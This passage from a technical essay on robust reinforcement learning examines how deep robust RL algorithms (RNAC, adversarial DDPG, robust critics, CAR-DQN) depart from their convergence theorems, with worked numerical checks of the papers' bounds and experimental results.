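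This is a worst case, and the policy's actual loss may be far smaller. If the approximation is too high by the same amount in every state, the policy doesn't change. But a critic's training loss can't be used in place of ε. A critic that is exact at 999,999 states and off by 1 at the one remaining state has a mean squared error of one millionth, while ε is 1.

A robust model can reduce the return lost to approximation. *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) studies state aggregation, which gives all the states in a group one shared value. Its robust formulation improves the bound on the lost return by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Here robustness protects against errors from grouping the states, rather than against uncertainty about the system being controlled.

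### Learning without the nominal probabilities

Tamar and colleagues sample states to reduce computation, but they assume the uncertainty set is known. A simulator usually returns only a next state, not the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) therefore describes the set as a fixed region, such as a small sphere, around the unknown probabilities.

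Since the program doesn't know where the centre is, it can't cut off the parts of the sphere where a probability would be negative. It works with the whole sphere, and the theorem pays for the difference. Let b be the furthest that any point of the whole sphere lies from the valid part, adding up the differences in all probabilities. For Q-learning with a table, which stores a value for each state and action, Roy and colleagues prove convergence if γ(1 + b) < 1. The relative error of the resulting values is then at most

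$$\frac{\gamma b}{1 - \gamma(1+b)}$$

At γ = 0.99, b must stay below 0.0101. With b = 0.001 the error can be 11% of the largest optimal value, and with b = 0.005 it can be 98%.

For large problems, they prove that linear methods converge under an assumption similar to that of Tamar and colleagues. For smooth nonlinear functions, which include many neural networks, they prove only that gradient descent reaches a local minimum of a loss that measures how far the values are from satisfying the projected robust equation. The value function at a local minimum can be poor, and the result does not bound the policy's worst-case return.

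Panaganti and Kalathil (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, go further for linear functions and bound the loss of the learned policy. Their algorithm alternates between estimating a policy's robust value from simulator data and switching to the policy that looks best under the estimate. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how many future steps each update uses. The proof needs the following constant to be below 1:

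$$c = \frac{\beta(2-\lambda) + \rho\gamma}{1-\beta\lambda}$$

Here β comes from the condition on the probabilities, and ρ measures the mismatch between the true region and the one the program uses. When the expression is multiplied out, λ cancels, and c is below 1 exactly when 2β + ργ is below 1. Since β is at least γ, the theorem requires the discount factor γ to be below one half. Rewards more than seven steps away then count for less than 1%, and on EXL-50U seven steps last 0.7 milliseconds.

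At least part of this restriction comes from the proof. When λ and ρ are both 0, the operator is the plain robust update. According to Tamar and colleagues, that update shrinks differences by a factor of β, but the formula gives 2β. Panaganti and Kalathil also report that their algorithm converged in tests that broke the assumption on the discount factor. Averaged over 100 runs on three standard control tasks with altered physics or random actions, the linear method did about as well as neural networks trained with a related robust method.

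Their bound on the final policy replaces the largest error at any state with an average. This is a real advantage, because an average is much easier to estimate. In exchange, the bound contains two constants, C₁ and C₂, that compare the states the data cover with the states where errors matter. It is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{C_1C_2}\;c}{(1-c)^3}\,\delta$$

where δ limits how far the linear family is from the robust values of the policies. With γ = 0.4, λ and ρ at 0, and probabilities that may rise by 5%, c is 0.84 and the factor is 410 even if both constants are 1.

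### An uncertainty set built from pairs of samples

Zhou and colleagues choose uncertainty sets that an algorithm can handle. Many common sets are impractical in a large state space. One requires finding the lowest value over all states at every update, and others require a separate optimization for each state and action.

Their double-sampling set avoids both. For each state and action the simulator draws m next states, and nature may shift the weights on these samples away from equal. With m = 2, the number they use in experiments, the critic's target is

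$$r + \gamma\Big[\tfrac12\big(V(s_1') + V(s_2')\big) - \delta\,\big|V(s_1') - V(s_2')\big|\Big]$$

The algorithm picks the worse of the two samples with probability ½ + δ. The target's average over many draws equals the exact robust update for some uncertainty set, so the algorithm never has to search for the worst model. But it needs a simulator that can restart from any state, as the widely used physics simulator MuJoCo can.

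The contraction condition holds if the radius δ is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), because no next state then becomes more than 1/γ times as probable as it is under the nominal model. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.005, which allows the probability of the worse of two equally likely samples to rise from 50% to about 50.5%.

Zhou and colleagues define such a set only through the sampling rule, so it is hard to tell which plants it contains. For a single bad outcome of probability p, the rule raises the probability to p + 2δp(1 − p). With γ = 0.99, a loss probability of 0.02 rises to 0.0202 at the largest δ the proof allows. Even if nature always picks the worse sample, it rises only to 0.0396, so two samples can't represent an engineer's belief that the true probability may be 0.10. The set also contains only mixtures of outcomes that the simulator already produces. If the simulator is deterministic,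 both samples are the same and the penalty is 0.

Zhou and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 that for any f-divergence and any positive radius, however small, there is a nominal model that settles quickly into its long-run behaviour but for which the resulting set violates the condition. The f-divergences, which include relative entropy and total variation, compare two distributions by averaging a convex function of their probability ratios.

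The proof multiplies the probability of a rare transition by 1/γ, which breaks the condition. The rarer the transition, the less this change adds to the divergence. At γ = 0.99 and a nominal probability of 0.02, the relative entropy is about one millionth. With two next states, an engineer who set the radius from data by Iyengar's formula would need about 1.8 million observations of that state and action to make it small enough to exclude this change. For a fixed finite model, a small enough relative-entropy ball still satisfies the condition, but how small depends on the probability of the model's rarest transition, which the user of a large simulator doesn't know.

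### A set that turns into a penalty on the weights

The other set that Zhou and colleagues propose uses an integral probability metric, which measures how much two distributions can differ in the average of any function from a chosen class. They choose linear combinations of the critic's own features with a weight vector of length at most 1. The worst case then has a simple form:

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')V_w(s') = \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')V_w(s') - \delta\,\|w_{2:d}\|$$

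The weight w₁ belongs to a constant feature, and the norm covers the other weights. The derivation allows negative probabilities, which is harmless if every next state has positive nominal probability and δ is small. The contraction here requires only a radius below (1 − γ)/γ times the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix, with no limit on probability ratios. That eigenvalue is close to 0 when some features nearly duplicate others.

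The penalty in this formula is the same for every state and action, so it lowers each action's update equally and never changes which action is best. If V solves the ordinary Bellman equation with weights w, then V minus γδ‖w₂:d‖/(1 − γ) solves the robust one. As long as the formula is exact and episodes never end, the optimal robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy. A proof of convergence to the robust optimum is correct in this case, but ordinary training aims for the same policy. The double-sampling penalty, by contrast, is larger for actions with more varied outcomes and can change the policy.

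For neural critics, Zhou and colleagues apply the same penalty to all the network's parameters except the bias of the last layer. They describe the linear formula as a guide for this step and acknowledge in an appendix that the result "may not directly match any specific uncertainty set".

For many networks, a penalty on the norm of the weights can't exactly match a worst case over a set of models. Take a single hidden unit with ReLU activation, so that V(s) = a · max(0, bs). The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give the same V at every state, but their norms are about 1.4 and 10. The worst case depends only on V, so it is the same for both networks. The penalty is about seven times as large for the second. It may still improve training, but the theorem for linear value functions gives no reason to expect robustness from it.

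### Three error terms

The robust natural actor-critic (RNAC) of Zhou and colleagues trains its critic to estimate the robust value of the current policy. For linear critics and a matching class of policies, they bound the expected shortfall from the optimal robust value by a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^* - V^{\pi_T}\big] \le \underbrace{O(e^{-T})}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{O(\epsilon_{\text{stat}})}_{\text{statistical}} + \underbrace{O(\epsilon_{\text{bias}})}_{\text{approximation}}$$

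The optimization term shrinks as the number of rounds T grows, and the statistical term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples per round. The approximation term measures how badly the chosen functions fit the true robust values, and more training does not reduce it. Ignoring that term, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

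The formal version includes constants that the O-notation omits. One is M, the largest ratio, across all states and all models in the set, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often an episode starts there. The statistical and approximation errors are multiplied by 2/(1 − γ) + 2M/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this factor is 20,200 when M has its lowest possible value of 1, close to the 19,800 of the simpler derivation. The optimization term is multiplied by 1 − (1 − γ)/M each round. With the same γ and M = 10, it is still 23% of its initial size after 1,465 rounds, the length of a typical run in the paper's experiments.

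This fast version of the theorem also requires the policy step size to grow by a factor of at least M/(1 − γ) each round, which is at least a hundredfold at γ = 0.99. Neural networks are not normally trained this way, and Zhou and colleagues note that practitioners prefer constant steps. For constant steps, they prove a slower rate that requires about 1/ε³ samples. That result bounds the average shortfall of all the policies produced during training, but a user deploys only one of them, often the last.

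### What the networks did in tests

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues combined the robust targets with PPO and neural networks. The robustness enters through the critic's target, as in the algorithm of Mankowitz and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues trained for 3 million steps on each of three simulated walking or running robots in MuJoCo (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah), then changed the physics by stiffening the leg or foot joints or cutting the range of a back actuator to as little as 30% of normal.

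Averaged over 30 runs, RNAC's return fell more slowly than ordinary PPO's as the changes to the robots grew. On the unchanged robots, RNAC's return was slightly lower than PPO's with double sampling, and about the same or sometimes higher with the weight penalty. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weight-penalty result to a general benefit of regularizing the network. That explanation fits the algebra above better than one based on worst-case models.

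The double-sampling radius was 1/6 at a discount factor of 0.99, about 33 times the limit in the proof. Nature picked the worse sample two times out of three. Since the proof's condition is only sufficient, training could still converge, and the returns suggest that it did well enough. But the theorem does not cover these runs, so their success can't confirm it.

The test conditions also lie outside the set of models used in training. Zhou and colleagues made the simulator random by adding noise of at most 0.005 to the actions, and double sampling can only reweight the outcomes of that noise. A much stiffer leg moves the robot to states that the noise can't reach, so even a perfect solution of the robust problem would carry no guarantee under those conditions.

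How robust RNAC looks also depends on what it is compared with. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy, did about as well as RNAC when gravity changed in Hopper, and worse when the leg joint stiffened. On HalfCheetah, SAC earned more than 14,000 while all the PPO-based methods earned less than 3,000, but Zhou and colleagues left SAC out of the robustness comparison for that robot. SAC's policy could lose most of its return there and still do better than the others in the worst case.

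The most striking results come from TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target within two metres. The robot drives at 15 cm per second, and the policy controls only how fast it turns, with commands from −2 to 2. In the test, a disturbance between 1.0 and 1.5 pushed every command in the same direction.

| Method | Targets reached, double-sampling comparison | Targets reached, weight-penalty comparison |
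|---|---|---|
| RNAC | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with random action noise in training | 67.5% | 13% |
| PPO with randomized dynamics in training | 9% | 2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues also show RNAC reaching the target on the physical robot where ordinary PPO fails. This is good evidence that these particular policies tolerate a steady push to one side, but weak evidence for the theory, because the training noise for double sampling was at most 0.5 in either direction and the simulator for the weight penalty had no noise. The policies with the weight penalty reached every target, even though in the linear theory that penalty does not change the optimal policy. Something about the training helped, but these tests don't isolate what.

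### Theorems for general function classes

Zhou and colleagues prove a guarantee for the double-sampling set with smooth policies and any finite class of value functions, not only linear ones. It again covers the average policy of the run. The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 16 times the data. The guarantee rests on three assumptions common in this kind of theory.

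Completeness means that the robust update of any function in the class is also in the class, or close to it. The approximation term contains the worst violation of completeness over all policies and all functions in the class. Completeness is a stronger requirement than having the correct value function in the class, and enlarging the class does not always help, because the class must then also fit the update of each new function. Zhou and colleagues show that linear functions are complete under double sampling if the nominal transitions and rewards are linear in the features. They give no comparable result for neural networks on a physics simulator.

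Coverage means that the training data include the states and actions that matter for the optimal policy. The theorem assumes that a finite constant bounds how much larger errors can be where the optimal policy goes than where the current policy goes. A good controller keeps the plasma near the midplane and so produces little data about large displacements, which may make this constant enormous.

The theorem also assumes an optimization oracle, a procedure that finds the best-fitting function in the class exactly. For linear functions, solving a system of equations finds it, but gradient training of a neural network is not guaranteed to. Zhou and colleagues point out that several earlier works on robust learning with function approximation assume, explicitly or implicitly, a different oracle, which approximately computes the robust update.

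The theorem assumes a finite class of functions. Networks stored on a computer meet this assumption because each weight has finite precision, but the statistical error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of functions. A critic like those in the MuJoCo tests, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has about 5,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the logarithm is about 110,000. With 2,048 samples per round and values up to 100, the leading part of the error is then above 700, before any hidden constants. A sharper measure of the size of the class would give a smaller number, but this theorem does not use one.

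### Which terms can a user measure?

Theorists have a reasonable case for bounds of this kind, because each source of error has its own term and the terms shrink when the user adds rounds, samples or better features. A method without such a proof could fail in ways that these additions would not fix, as in the example with A and B, where the method fails even though its family contains the exact answer. The theorems also influence design. Zhou and colleagues arrived at double sampling because they needed a robust update they could estimate without bias from one simulator.

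To turn a bound into a promise about one saved network, however, a user needs numbers for the terms.

| Term | What the bound requires | What a user has after training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Number of rounds; the ratio M for the optimal policy under every model in the set | Number of rounds |
| Statistical | Number of samples; how quickly the plant settles under each policy; constants that the rate omits | Number of samples |
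| Approximation | Distance between the function class and the robust values of all policies | Errors at sampled states, for one policy |

The missing entries are hard to obtain because M depends on the optimal robust policy, which the user is trying to find, and the approximation term is a maximum over policies that the program never trained. The user can try a larger network and see whether the results improve, but can't tell from an improvement how much error remains.

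Even when all the numbers in them are known, the bounds are on the average shortfall over training runs. Because a shortfall can't be negative, a bound on the average also limits the probability of a large shortfall in a single run. If the expected shortfall is at most 3, the probability that a run has a shortfall of 30 or more is at most one in ten.

With a frozen policy and critic, a user can estimate the robust update at a chosen state as accurately as needed by resetting the simulator to that state and drawing many pairs of next states. If the critic's value is no higher than the update, that state passes the lower-bound test from the exact theory. This check doesn't require M, a coverage constant or any assumption about how the training went. But a guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every state the plant can reach, and sampling covers only a finite number of them.

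## How published deep algorithms depart from their theorems

Zhou and colleagues trained neural networks with an uncertainty radius far above the limit in their own proof. Gaps like this are normal in papers that contain both a theorem and a deep algorithm. The theorem covers a procedure with exact steps that nobody can carry out on a large problem, so the code approximates those steps, and each approximation introduces an error. If the errors make the worst-case return look higher than it is, somebody may deploy a controller that is weaker than they believe, whereas an underestimate only leads them to give up some performance.

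### A game that converges from above

Tessler and colleagues prove convergence for the version of their problem in which, with fixed probability α, an adversary's action replaces the controller's. They treat this version as a game and repeat two steps.

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the controller's best policy against it.
2. Find the most harmful action in every state, given the values from step 1, and shift a fraction η of the adversary's probability to that action.

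With finitely many states and exact computation, each round multiplies the distance to the optimal robust value by at most 1 − η + γη. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.999, so halving the distance can take about 690 rounds, and each round requires solving an entire MDP exactly.

Suppose a plasma has a central zone and an edge zone. In the centre, a player can stay put for a reward of 0.8 or move to the edge for a reward of 1. At the edge, it can stay for a reward of 1 or eject the plasma, which earns nothing then or later. The discount factor is 0.9, η is 1, and the adversary takes over on 10% of steps. Play starts in the centre against an adversary that always stays put.

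| Round | Adversary | Controller's best reply | Return against this adversary | Robust value of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always stays put | Move to the edge | 9.98 | 5.26 |
| 2 | Ejects at the edge | Stay in the centre | 8.00 | 6.56 |
| 3 | Also moves the plasma outward from the centre | Stay in the centre | 6.56 | 6.56 |

The returns fall towards the optimal robust value of 6.56. Tessler and colleagues prove that this always happens, with the value never rising from one round to the next or dropping below the optimum. Stopping early therefore gives a number that is too high, here 9.98 for a policy that guarantees only 5.26. In the exact theory, value iteration started from 0 underestimates instead, and its early values were true lower bounds.

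### Ten steps for the controller, one for the adversary

The deep version builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action for each state. Both the controller and the adversary are neural networks. Tessler and colleagues train the controller for N gradient steps, then the adversary for one. They tried values of N from 2 to 20 and chose 10 for the replacement version, with α = 0.1.

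The controller's ten gradient steps don't produce a best reply to the current adversary, so it may earn less than it could. The adversary's single gradient step doesn't find the most harmful action in every state, so it may do less than the maximum damage. Whichever effect is larger, the training return is measured against one particular adversary, so apart from estimation noise it is at least the controller's robust value.

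The exact procedure also lets the adversary randomise. With η = 0.1, the adversary keeps 90% of its old behaviour and adds 10% of the new action. A network that outputs one action per state can't represent this mixture, so a gradient step has to change the action itself. Tessler and colleagues expect the gradual version to be less sensitive to errors, but they leave the error analysis to future work because a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the controller's policy. In the plasma example, the controller's best reply in the centre switches completely between rounds 1 and 2.

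The other version of their problem, in which the adversary blends its action into every command, has a further difficulty. The optimal policy may have to randomise, as Tessler and colleagues show with a single state. The controller chooses a and the adversary chooses b, both between −1 and 1, and the reward is

$$\big((1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b\big)^2$$

At α = 0.1, if the controller always plays 1, the adversary replies with b = −1 and the reward is 0.8² = 0.64. If the controller instead tosses a fair coin between 1 and −1, the adversary can't tell which way to push, and the expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², which is at least 0.81. A deterministic network therefore loses about a fifth of the achievable worst-case reward in this example, however well it is trained. If both sides play exact best replies without randomising, they never converge, because the controller switches sign whenever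 the adversary does.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge these departures in a section headed "Theory versus Practice." They explain that the search over deterministic policies is suboptimal for the blending version and that neural networks replace exact computation. They conclude that "convergence can not be ensured and the approach should be seen as a heuristic."

### Checking the theorem against the training runs

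Tessler and colleagues also tested how closely the networks followed the theory. For the replacement version, the theorem gives the same optimal value whether the controller or the adversary commits first, so reversing the training ratio should not have changed performance. When they reversed it, giving the adversary several updates for each update of the controller, performance fell.

They suggest two explanations for the drop. One is that the reversed arrangement gave the controller fewer updates, because the total number of training steps was the same in both arrangements. The other is that the faster adversary drove the pair to a poor solution sooner. A longer run with equal numbers of controller updates would help distinguish between them. Either way, the drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares exact solutions. It suggests that at least one arrangement stopped short of a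 solution, but this isn't certain, because most of their tests used random actions and altered masses instead of a worst-case adversary, and two policies with the same robust value can score differently on such tests.

Another experiment varied whether the adversary acted during data collection. In the exact theory this makes no difference, because the procedure updates every state and exploration plays no role. The blending version got most of its improvement from data the controller collected alone, but the replacement version improved only when the adversary also acted during collection. The replacement version beat ordinary DDPG even without added exploration noise, so part of its advantage probably comes from the adversary pushing the robot into states it would otherwise miss.

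In most of the simulated robot tasks, both versions beat ordinary DDPG, with and without disturbances. On InvertedPendulum, where the task is to balance a pole, the replacement version did worse than the non-robust baseline. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which they had tuned on Hopper, may have suited this task poorly, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the controller to learn the task at all. The second explanation would be a problem with the objective as well as the training. If an adversary that controls 10% of steps can topple the pole whatever the controller does, all policies have nearly the same robust value, and maximising that value does little to favour good policies over bad ones.

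The tests on heavier and lighter robots fall outside the theorem for another reason. In every model in the replacement version's uncertainty set, the original robot executes the controller's own action with probability 1 − α. A robot with a different mass responds differently to every action, so it is outside that set. Good results in these tests are useful evidence about the trained policies, but even an exact solution of the game would have no guarantee for altered masses.

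### Three simulators and a critic

Mankowitz and colleagues change the critic instead of adding an adversary network. They prove that a robust Bellman operator with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy is a contraction. Their proof represents the value function as a vector with one entry for each of finitely many states, but their program fits a neural critic to samples.

The critic has three layers of 500 units and is trained on batches of 1,024 stored transitions, so fitting one batch also changes the values of states outside it. The policy changes too, so the critic is trained toward the fixed point of a different operator in each round. The bound on the final loss is the same as the one for approximate value iteration, and its ε is again the largest error at any state, which is not measured during training.

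The data come only from the nominal simulator. To compute a target, the program finds the next state that each of three simulators would produce and takes the lowest of the critic's three estimates. Two of those states come from altered physics, so the stored data may contain few states like them, and the critic's estimates for them can be too high or too low.

Using three simulators causes two errors with opposite signs. Suppose a pole swings between a left and a right position, each step earns 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a fall ends all rewards. A short pole falls with probability 0.1 each time it is on the left and never on the right. A long pole does the reverse. Starting from the left, the policy earns 6.68 with the short pole, which is the worse case, and 7.01 with the long one.

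The robust update picks the worse pole separately in each position, as if the pole could change length in mid-swing. It gives 5.26, which is lower than the return with any fixed pole on the list. But suppose a medium pole that is not on the list falls with probability 0.2 in both positions. Its return is 3.57, so 5.26 is much too high for the full range of lengths, and nobody can tell from 5.26 alone which of the two errors is larger.

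Sampling also introduces a subtler bias. In the formula that Mankowitz and colleagues print, each estimate uses one sampled next action, and the program takes the minimum of the estimates. The minimum of three noisy estimates is on average lower than the smallest of their true means. If the three means are equal and the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the minimum is too low by 0.85σ on average. At γ = 0.99, a bias of that size at every step would add up to about 84σ. This makes the critic pessimistic, but it doesn't change the policy if the bias is the same for all actions.

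### Results beyond the trained range

Mankowitz and colleagues compared a robust agent with an ordinary one on nine simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained on three settings of one physical parameter and tested on three others. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, and they repeated each experiment five times. The robust agent had a higher average reward in all nine tasks.

These are strong results, but they don't test the theorem. In seven of the nine tasks, every test value in the appendix lies outside the range of the training values. The simulated walker, for example, was trained with thighs between 0.225 and 0.25 metres long and tested with thighs between 0.35 and 0.4 metres long. An exact solution for the three training models would guarantee nothing at those test values. For one cart-pole task, the paper also gives two different lists of test lengths, one of which includes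 a training value, 2.1 metres.

Further experiments on a cart-pole and a pendulum help explain the improvement. Training the ordinary agent on three times as many episodes didn't improve it and sometimes made it worse. The robust agent also beat domain randomization, in which an ordinary agent trains on data from all three simulators. So more data, or more varied data, doesn't explain the whole advantage. A softer variant, which used the average over the three simulators instead of the minimum, beat the ordinary agent on eight of the nine tasks but did not beat the robust agent. This suggests that the minimum itself contributes.

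The size of the robust agent's advantage depends on the nominal model and the task. Mankowitz and colleagues chose the smallest parameter value as the nominal model, to highlight how the robust agent copes with increasingly large changes. When they moved the cart-pole's nominal length to the middle or the top of the training values, closer to the test lengths, the ordinary and robust agents performed about equally well. The robust agent kept a clear lead on the pendulum when the nominal model used the middle value.

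The choice of the third simulator also mattered. On the pendulum, performance improved as that simulator approached the test conditions. On the cart-pole, a very long third pole of 3.5 metres made the robust agent worse on test poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres, though it still beat the ordinary agent. An exact method would show a similar loss, because adding a harder model to the set can lower the policy's return on the easier ones.

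### Small average errors, large local errors

A contraction bounds the largest error at any state, while a critic is usually trained to minimise an average error over sampled transitions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, examine how this difference affects policies under attack. Their attacker alters the observation, not the dynamics, but their argument about errors also applies when the dynamics are uncertain.

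They study Q-learning, which estimates a value Q for each state and action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The Bellman error is the difference between Q and its own update TQ. By the contraction argument behind Iyengar's stopping rule, the largest Bellman error limits the largest distance between Q and the fixed point Q\*:

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\|Q-TQ\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

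Li and colleagues show that the largest Bellman error can't generally be replaced by an average. They construct an MDP in which a small average Bellman error, measured in the L^p norm for any finite p, doesn't bound the largest error in Q.

They also construct a case in which a small average error leaves a policy open to attack almost everywhere. In a simple version, states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and an attacker can shift the policy's reading of the state by 0.01. The correct action is worth 0.5 more than the alternative. The wrong action's estimated value has 50 spikes, one every 0.02, each a millionth wide. Inside a spike, the estimate is too high by 1, so the policy chooses the wrong action.

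The spikes cover only 0.005% of the line, so the mean squared error for that action is 0.00005. A test on 10,000 random states has a 61% chance of missing them all. But every state is within 0.01 of a spike, so the attacker can cause a mistake anywhere. If the largest error were below 0.25, half the gap between the two actions, no spike could change the choice.

This result shows that such functions exist, not that gradient training produces them, and smooth networks may well not behave this way. But ordinary Atari networks do fail under tiny changes to the image. On RoadRunner, the ordinary network's average score fell from 41,492 to 0 when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

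With disturbed dynamics, nature can exploit only errors at next states that some model in the set can reach. A policy that chooses the highest estimate tends to select overestimates, while a minimum over simulators tends to select underestimates. The average training error doesn't show which effect is larger.

### The largest error also needs a substitute

Li and colleagues want to minimise the largest Bellman error, but nobody can compute it for an unknown environment with a continuous state space. Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, therefore replaces that error in several steps.

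The ideal objective weights each error by how often the policy visits the state and action, so a large error in a rarely visited state may count for little. It also requires a Bellman update at every altered observation, but the game continues from the true state, so the program has no reward or next state for an altered one and uses the update at the true state instead. Li and colleagues prove that this substitution changes the objective by at most a constant times the size of the alteration, provided the environment is smooth and the density of visits is bounded. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant contains a factor of at least 99, multiplied by how fast the transition probabilities change with the state and by the greatest density of visits. They warn that when the training objective falls below this discrepancy, the error it approximates may start to rise.

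The program also has to replace the maximum over all states with a weighted sum over one batch:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

Here e_i is the largest error over the allowed observations around sample i. For a batch with errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the plain average is 0.33. The weighted sum is 0.51 at λ = 1 and almost 1 at λ = 0.1. A small λ brings the sum close to the largest error in the batch, but errors outside the batch don't affect it at any λ.

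Finding e_i is a separate search problem, and Li and colleagues try two methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful observation by repeated gradient steps. It may miss the worst one, so it can understate the error. Interval bounds give a range that contains the network's output for every allowed observation, but the range may be wider than necessary, so this method can overstate the error.

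The choice greatly affects what anyone can prove afterwards. The table gives RoadRunner results averaged over 50 episodes. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN are earlier robust methods. The last column gives the estimated share of frames in which bounds on the network prove that no allowed alteration changes its action.

| Training method | Score without attack | Score under a PGD attack | Frames with a proof |
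|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 41,492 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0% |
| CAR-DQN with PGD | 49,700 | 43,286 | 0% |
| CAR-DQN with interval bounds | 49,398 | 49,456 | 76.0% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 99.4% |

CAR-DQN with PGD scored more than twice as much under attack as SA-DQN with PGD, which used the same settings. This is good evidence that CAR-DQN's training objective helps. But the bounds could not prove the CAR-DQN network's action safe in any frame. They may be too loose for this network, so the missing proofs don't show that an attack exists in every frame. RADIAL-DQN scored less than CAR-DQN with interval bounds, both with and without the attack, but had a proof for nearly every frame, so ranking the methods by score gives a different order from ranking them by proof.

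### An assumption that removes the conflict

The best-known claim in this work is that a policy can be robust to altered observations without losing any ordinary performance. Li and colleagues prove it under a consistency assumption: no allowed alteration leads to an observation with a different optimal action. The claim follows almost immediately, because an optimal policy then takes the same actions with or without the attack and earns the same return, which no policy can exceed.

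Without the assumption, the operator is not a contraction. Suppose the estimates are 10 for left and 0 for right at the true state, and 5.00 for left and 4.99 for right at a neighbouring observation. Raising 4.99 to 5.01 makes the policy choose right at that observation. The worst-case value at the true state then drops from 10 to 0, so a tiny change in one estimate causes a large change in the update.

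Li and colleagues argue that exceptions to the assumption are rare, estimating the volume of the excluded region as roughly ε to the power d, where ε is the size of the alteration and d is the number of state dimensions. That would be right if ties between actions occurred only at isolated points. But if the best action changes across a line in a square, the excluded region is a strip along the whole line. For a unit square, a line parallel to one side and ε = 0.01, the strip has an area of 0.02, while ε² is 0.0001.

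Even if the assumption fails in only a small volume of the state space, the policy may spend most of its time there. For example, a plasma controller might have only two actions, full voltage up and full voltage down. The correct action changes at the midplane, so a sensor error of 3 mm violates the assumption whenever the plasma is within 3 mm of the midplane. That region is only 6% of the range from −50 to 50 mm, but a good controller keeps the plasma there most of the time. The assumption is easier to accept for Atari screens, where changing each pixel by 1/255 rarely turns one game situation into another.

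Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extend the approach to PPO and continuous control. They build the consistency condition into the problem by limiting the attacker to observations with the same optimal action as the true state, and they argue that the difference from the unrestricted problem is negligible. They also argue that a policy gradient method should control the largest difference between probability distributions across states instead of an average. Like CAR-DQN, their algorithm optimises a surrogate for the quantity it is meant to control.

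Their theoretical analysis assumes a finite set of actions, but the MuJoCo tasks they use to test the PPO version have continuous ones. This matters for the consistency condition, which requires the optimal action to stay the same when the observation is altered. If the best voltage is proportional to the plasma's height, almost any error in the height reading changes it, so the condition would exclude nearly every alteration. The loss may still be small, because a slightly wrong voltage often does little harm. Showing this would require a bound on how quickly the return falls as the action moves away from the best one, which the consistency condition does not provide.

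### Which way the errors point

The substitutions in these papers differ in how they affect a user's picture of the finished controller.

| Paper | In the theorem or ideal objective | In the code | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Controller's exact best reply | Ten gradient steps | Policy weaker than the optimum |
| Tessler and colleagues | Most harmful action in every state | One gradient step | Worst-case return looks too high |
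| Tessler and colleagues | Randomised policies, where blending requires them | One action per state | Best achievable worst-case return is lower |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | Every model in the intended range | Three simulators | Worst-case return looks too high |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | One unknown but fixed parameter | A new worst case at every step | Worst-case return looks too low |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | Minimum of expected values | Minimum of samples | Worst-case return looks too low |
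| Mankowitz and colleagues | Exact update in every state | Squared error on nominal data | Either direction |
| Li and colleagues | Largest error over all states | Weighted errors in a batch | Largest error looks too small |
| Li and colleagues | Update at the altered observation | Update at the true state | Either direction, within a bound if the environment is smooth |
| Li and colleagues | Worst allowed observation | PGD search, or interval bounds | Error looks too small with PGD, too large with interval bounds |

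We can't count on an error that underestimates the return to cancel one that overestimates it, because nobody knows the size of either. A pessimistic critic also doesn't protect against models left out of its update. In the pole example, the update was pessimistic about the two poles on the list but still overestimated the return for the medium one.

### What a theorem can justify

A theorem that doesn't cover the final network can still identify a sensible update, rule out a bad one or suggest which quantity to measure. The published results give this some support. Tessler and colleagues have a convergence proof for the replacement version but not for the blending version. In their parameter sweep on Hopper, the replacement version responded predictably to α, with the best results between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes to the blending version's settings could change its performance radically.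 The theory correctly suggested which version would be easier to train, although the replacement version didn't perform best on every task. CAR-DQN's advantage over SA-DQN is similar evidence for paying attention to the largest errors.

This defence justifies claims about an algorithm's design. Mankowitz and colleagues could say, with evidence for each claim, that their critic's target approximates a robust Bellman update over three simulators, that the exact update converges when there are finitely many states, and that the trained agents received more reward on average in their tests. To claim that training converges to a robust policy, they would need a proof that covers the neural critic, the sampled data and the changing policy.

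Li and colleagues also claim more than their evidence supports. They plot CAR-DQN's scores with and without a ten-step PGD attack and take the overlap of the curves as evidence that the ordinary optimal policy and the optimal robust policy coincide. The overlap shows only that this attack barely lowered these networks' scores, not that either network is optimal or that a stronger attack would fail.

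## Linear systems where the right answer is known

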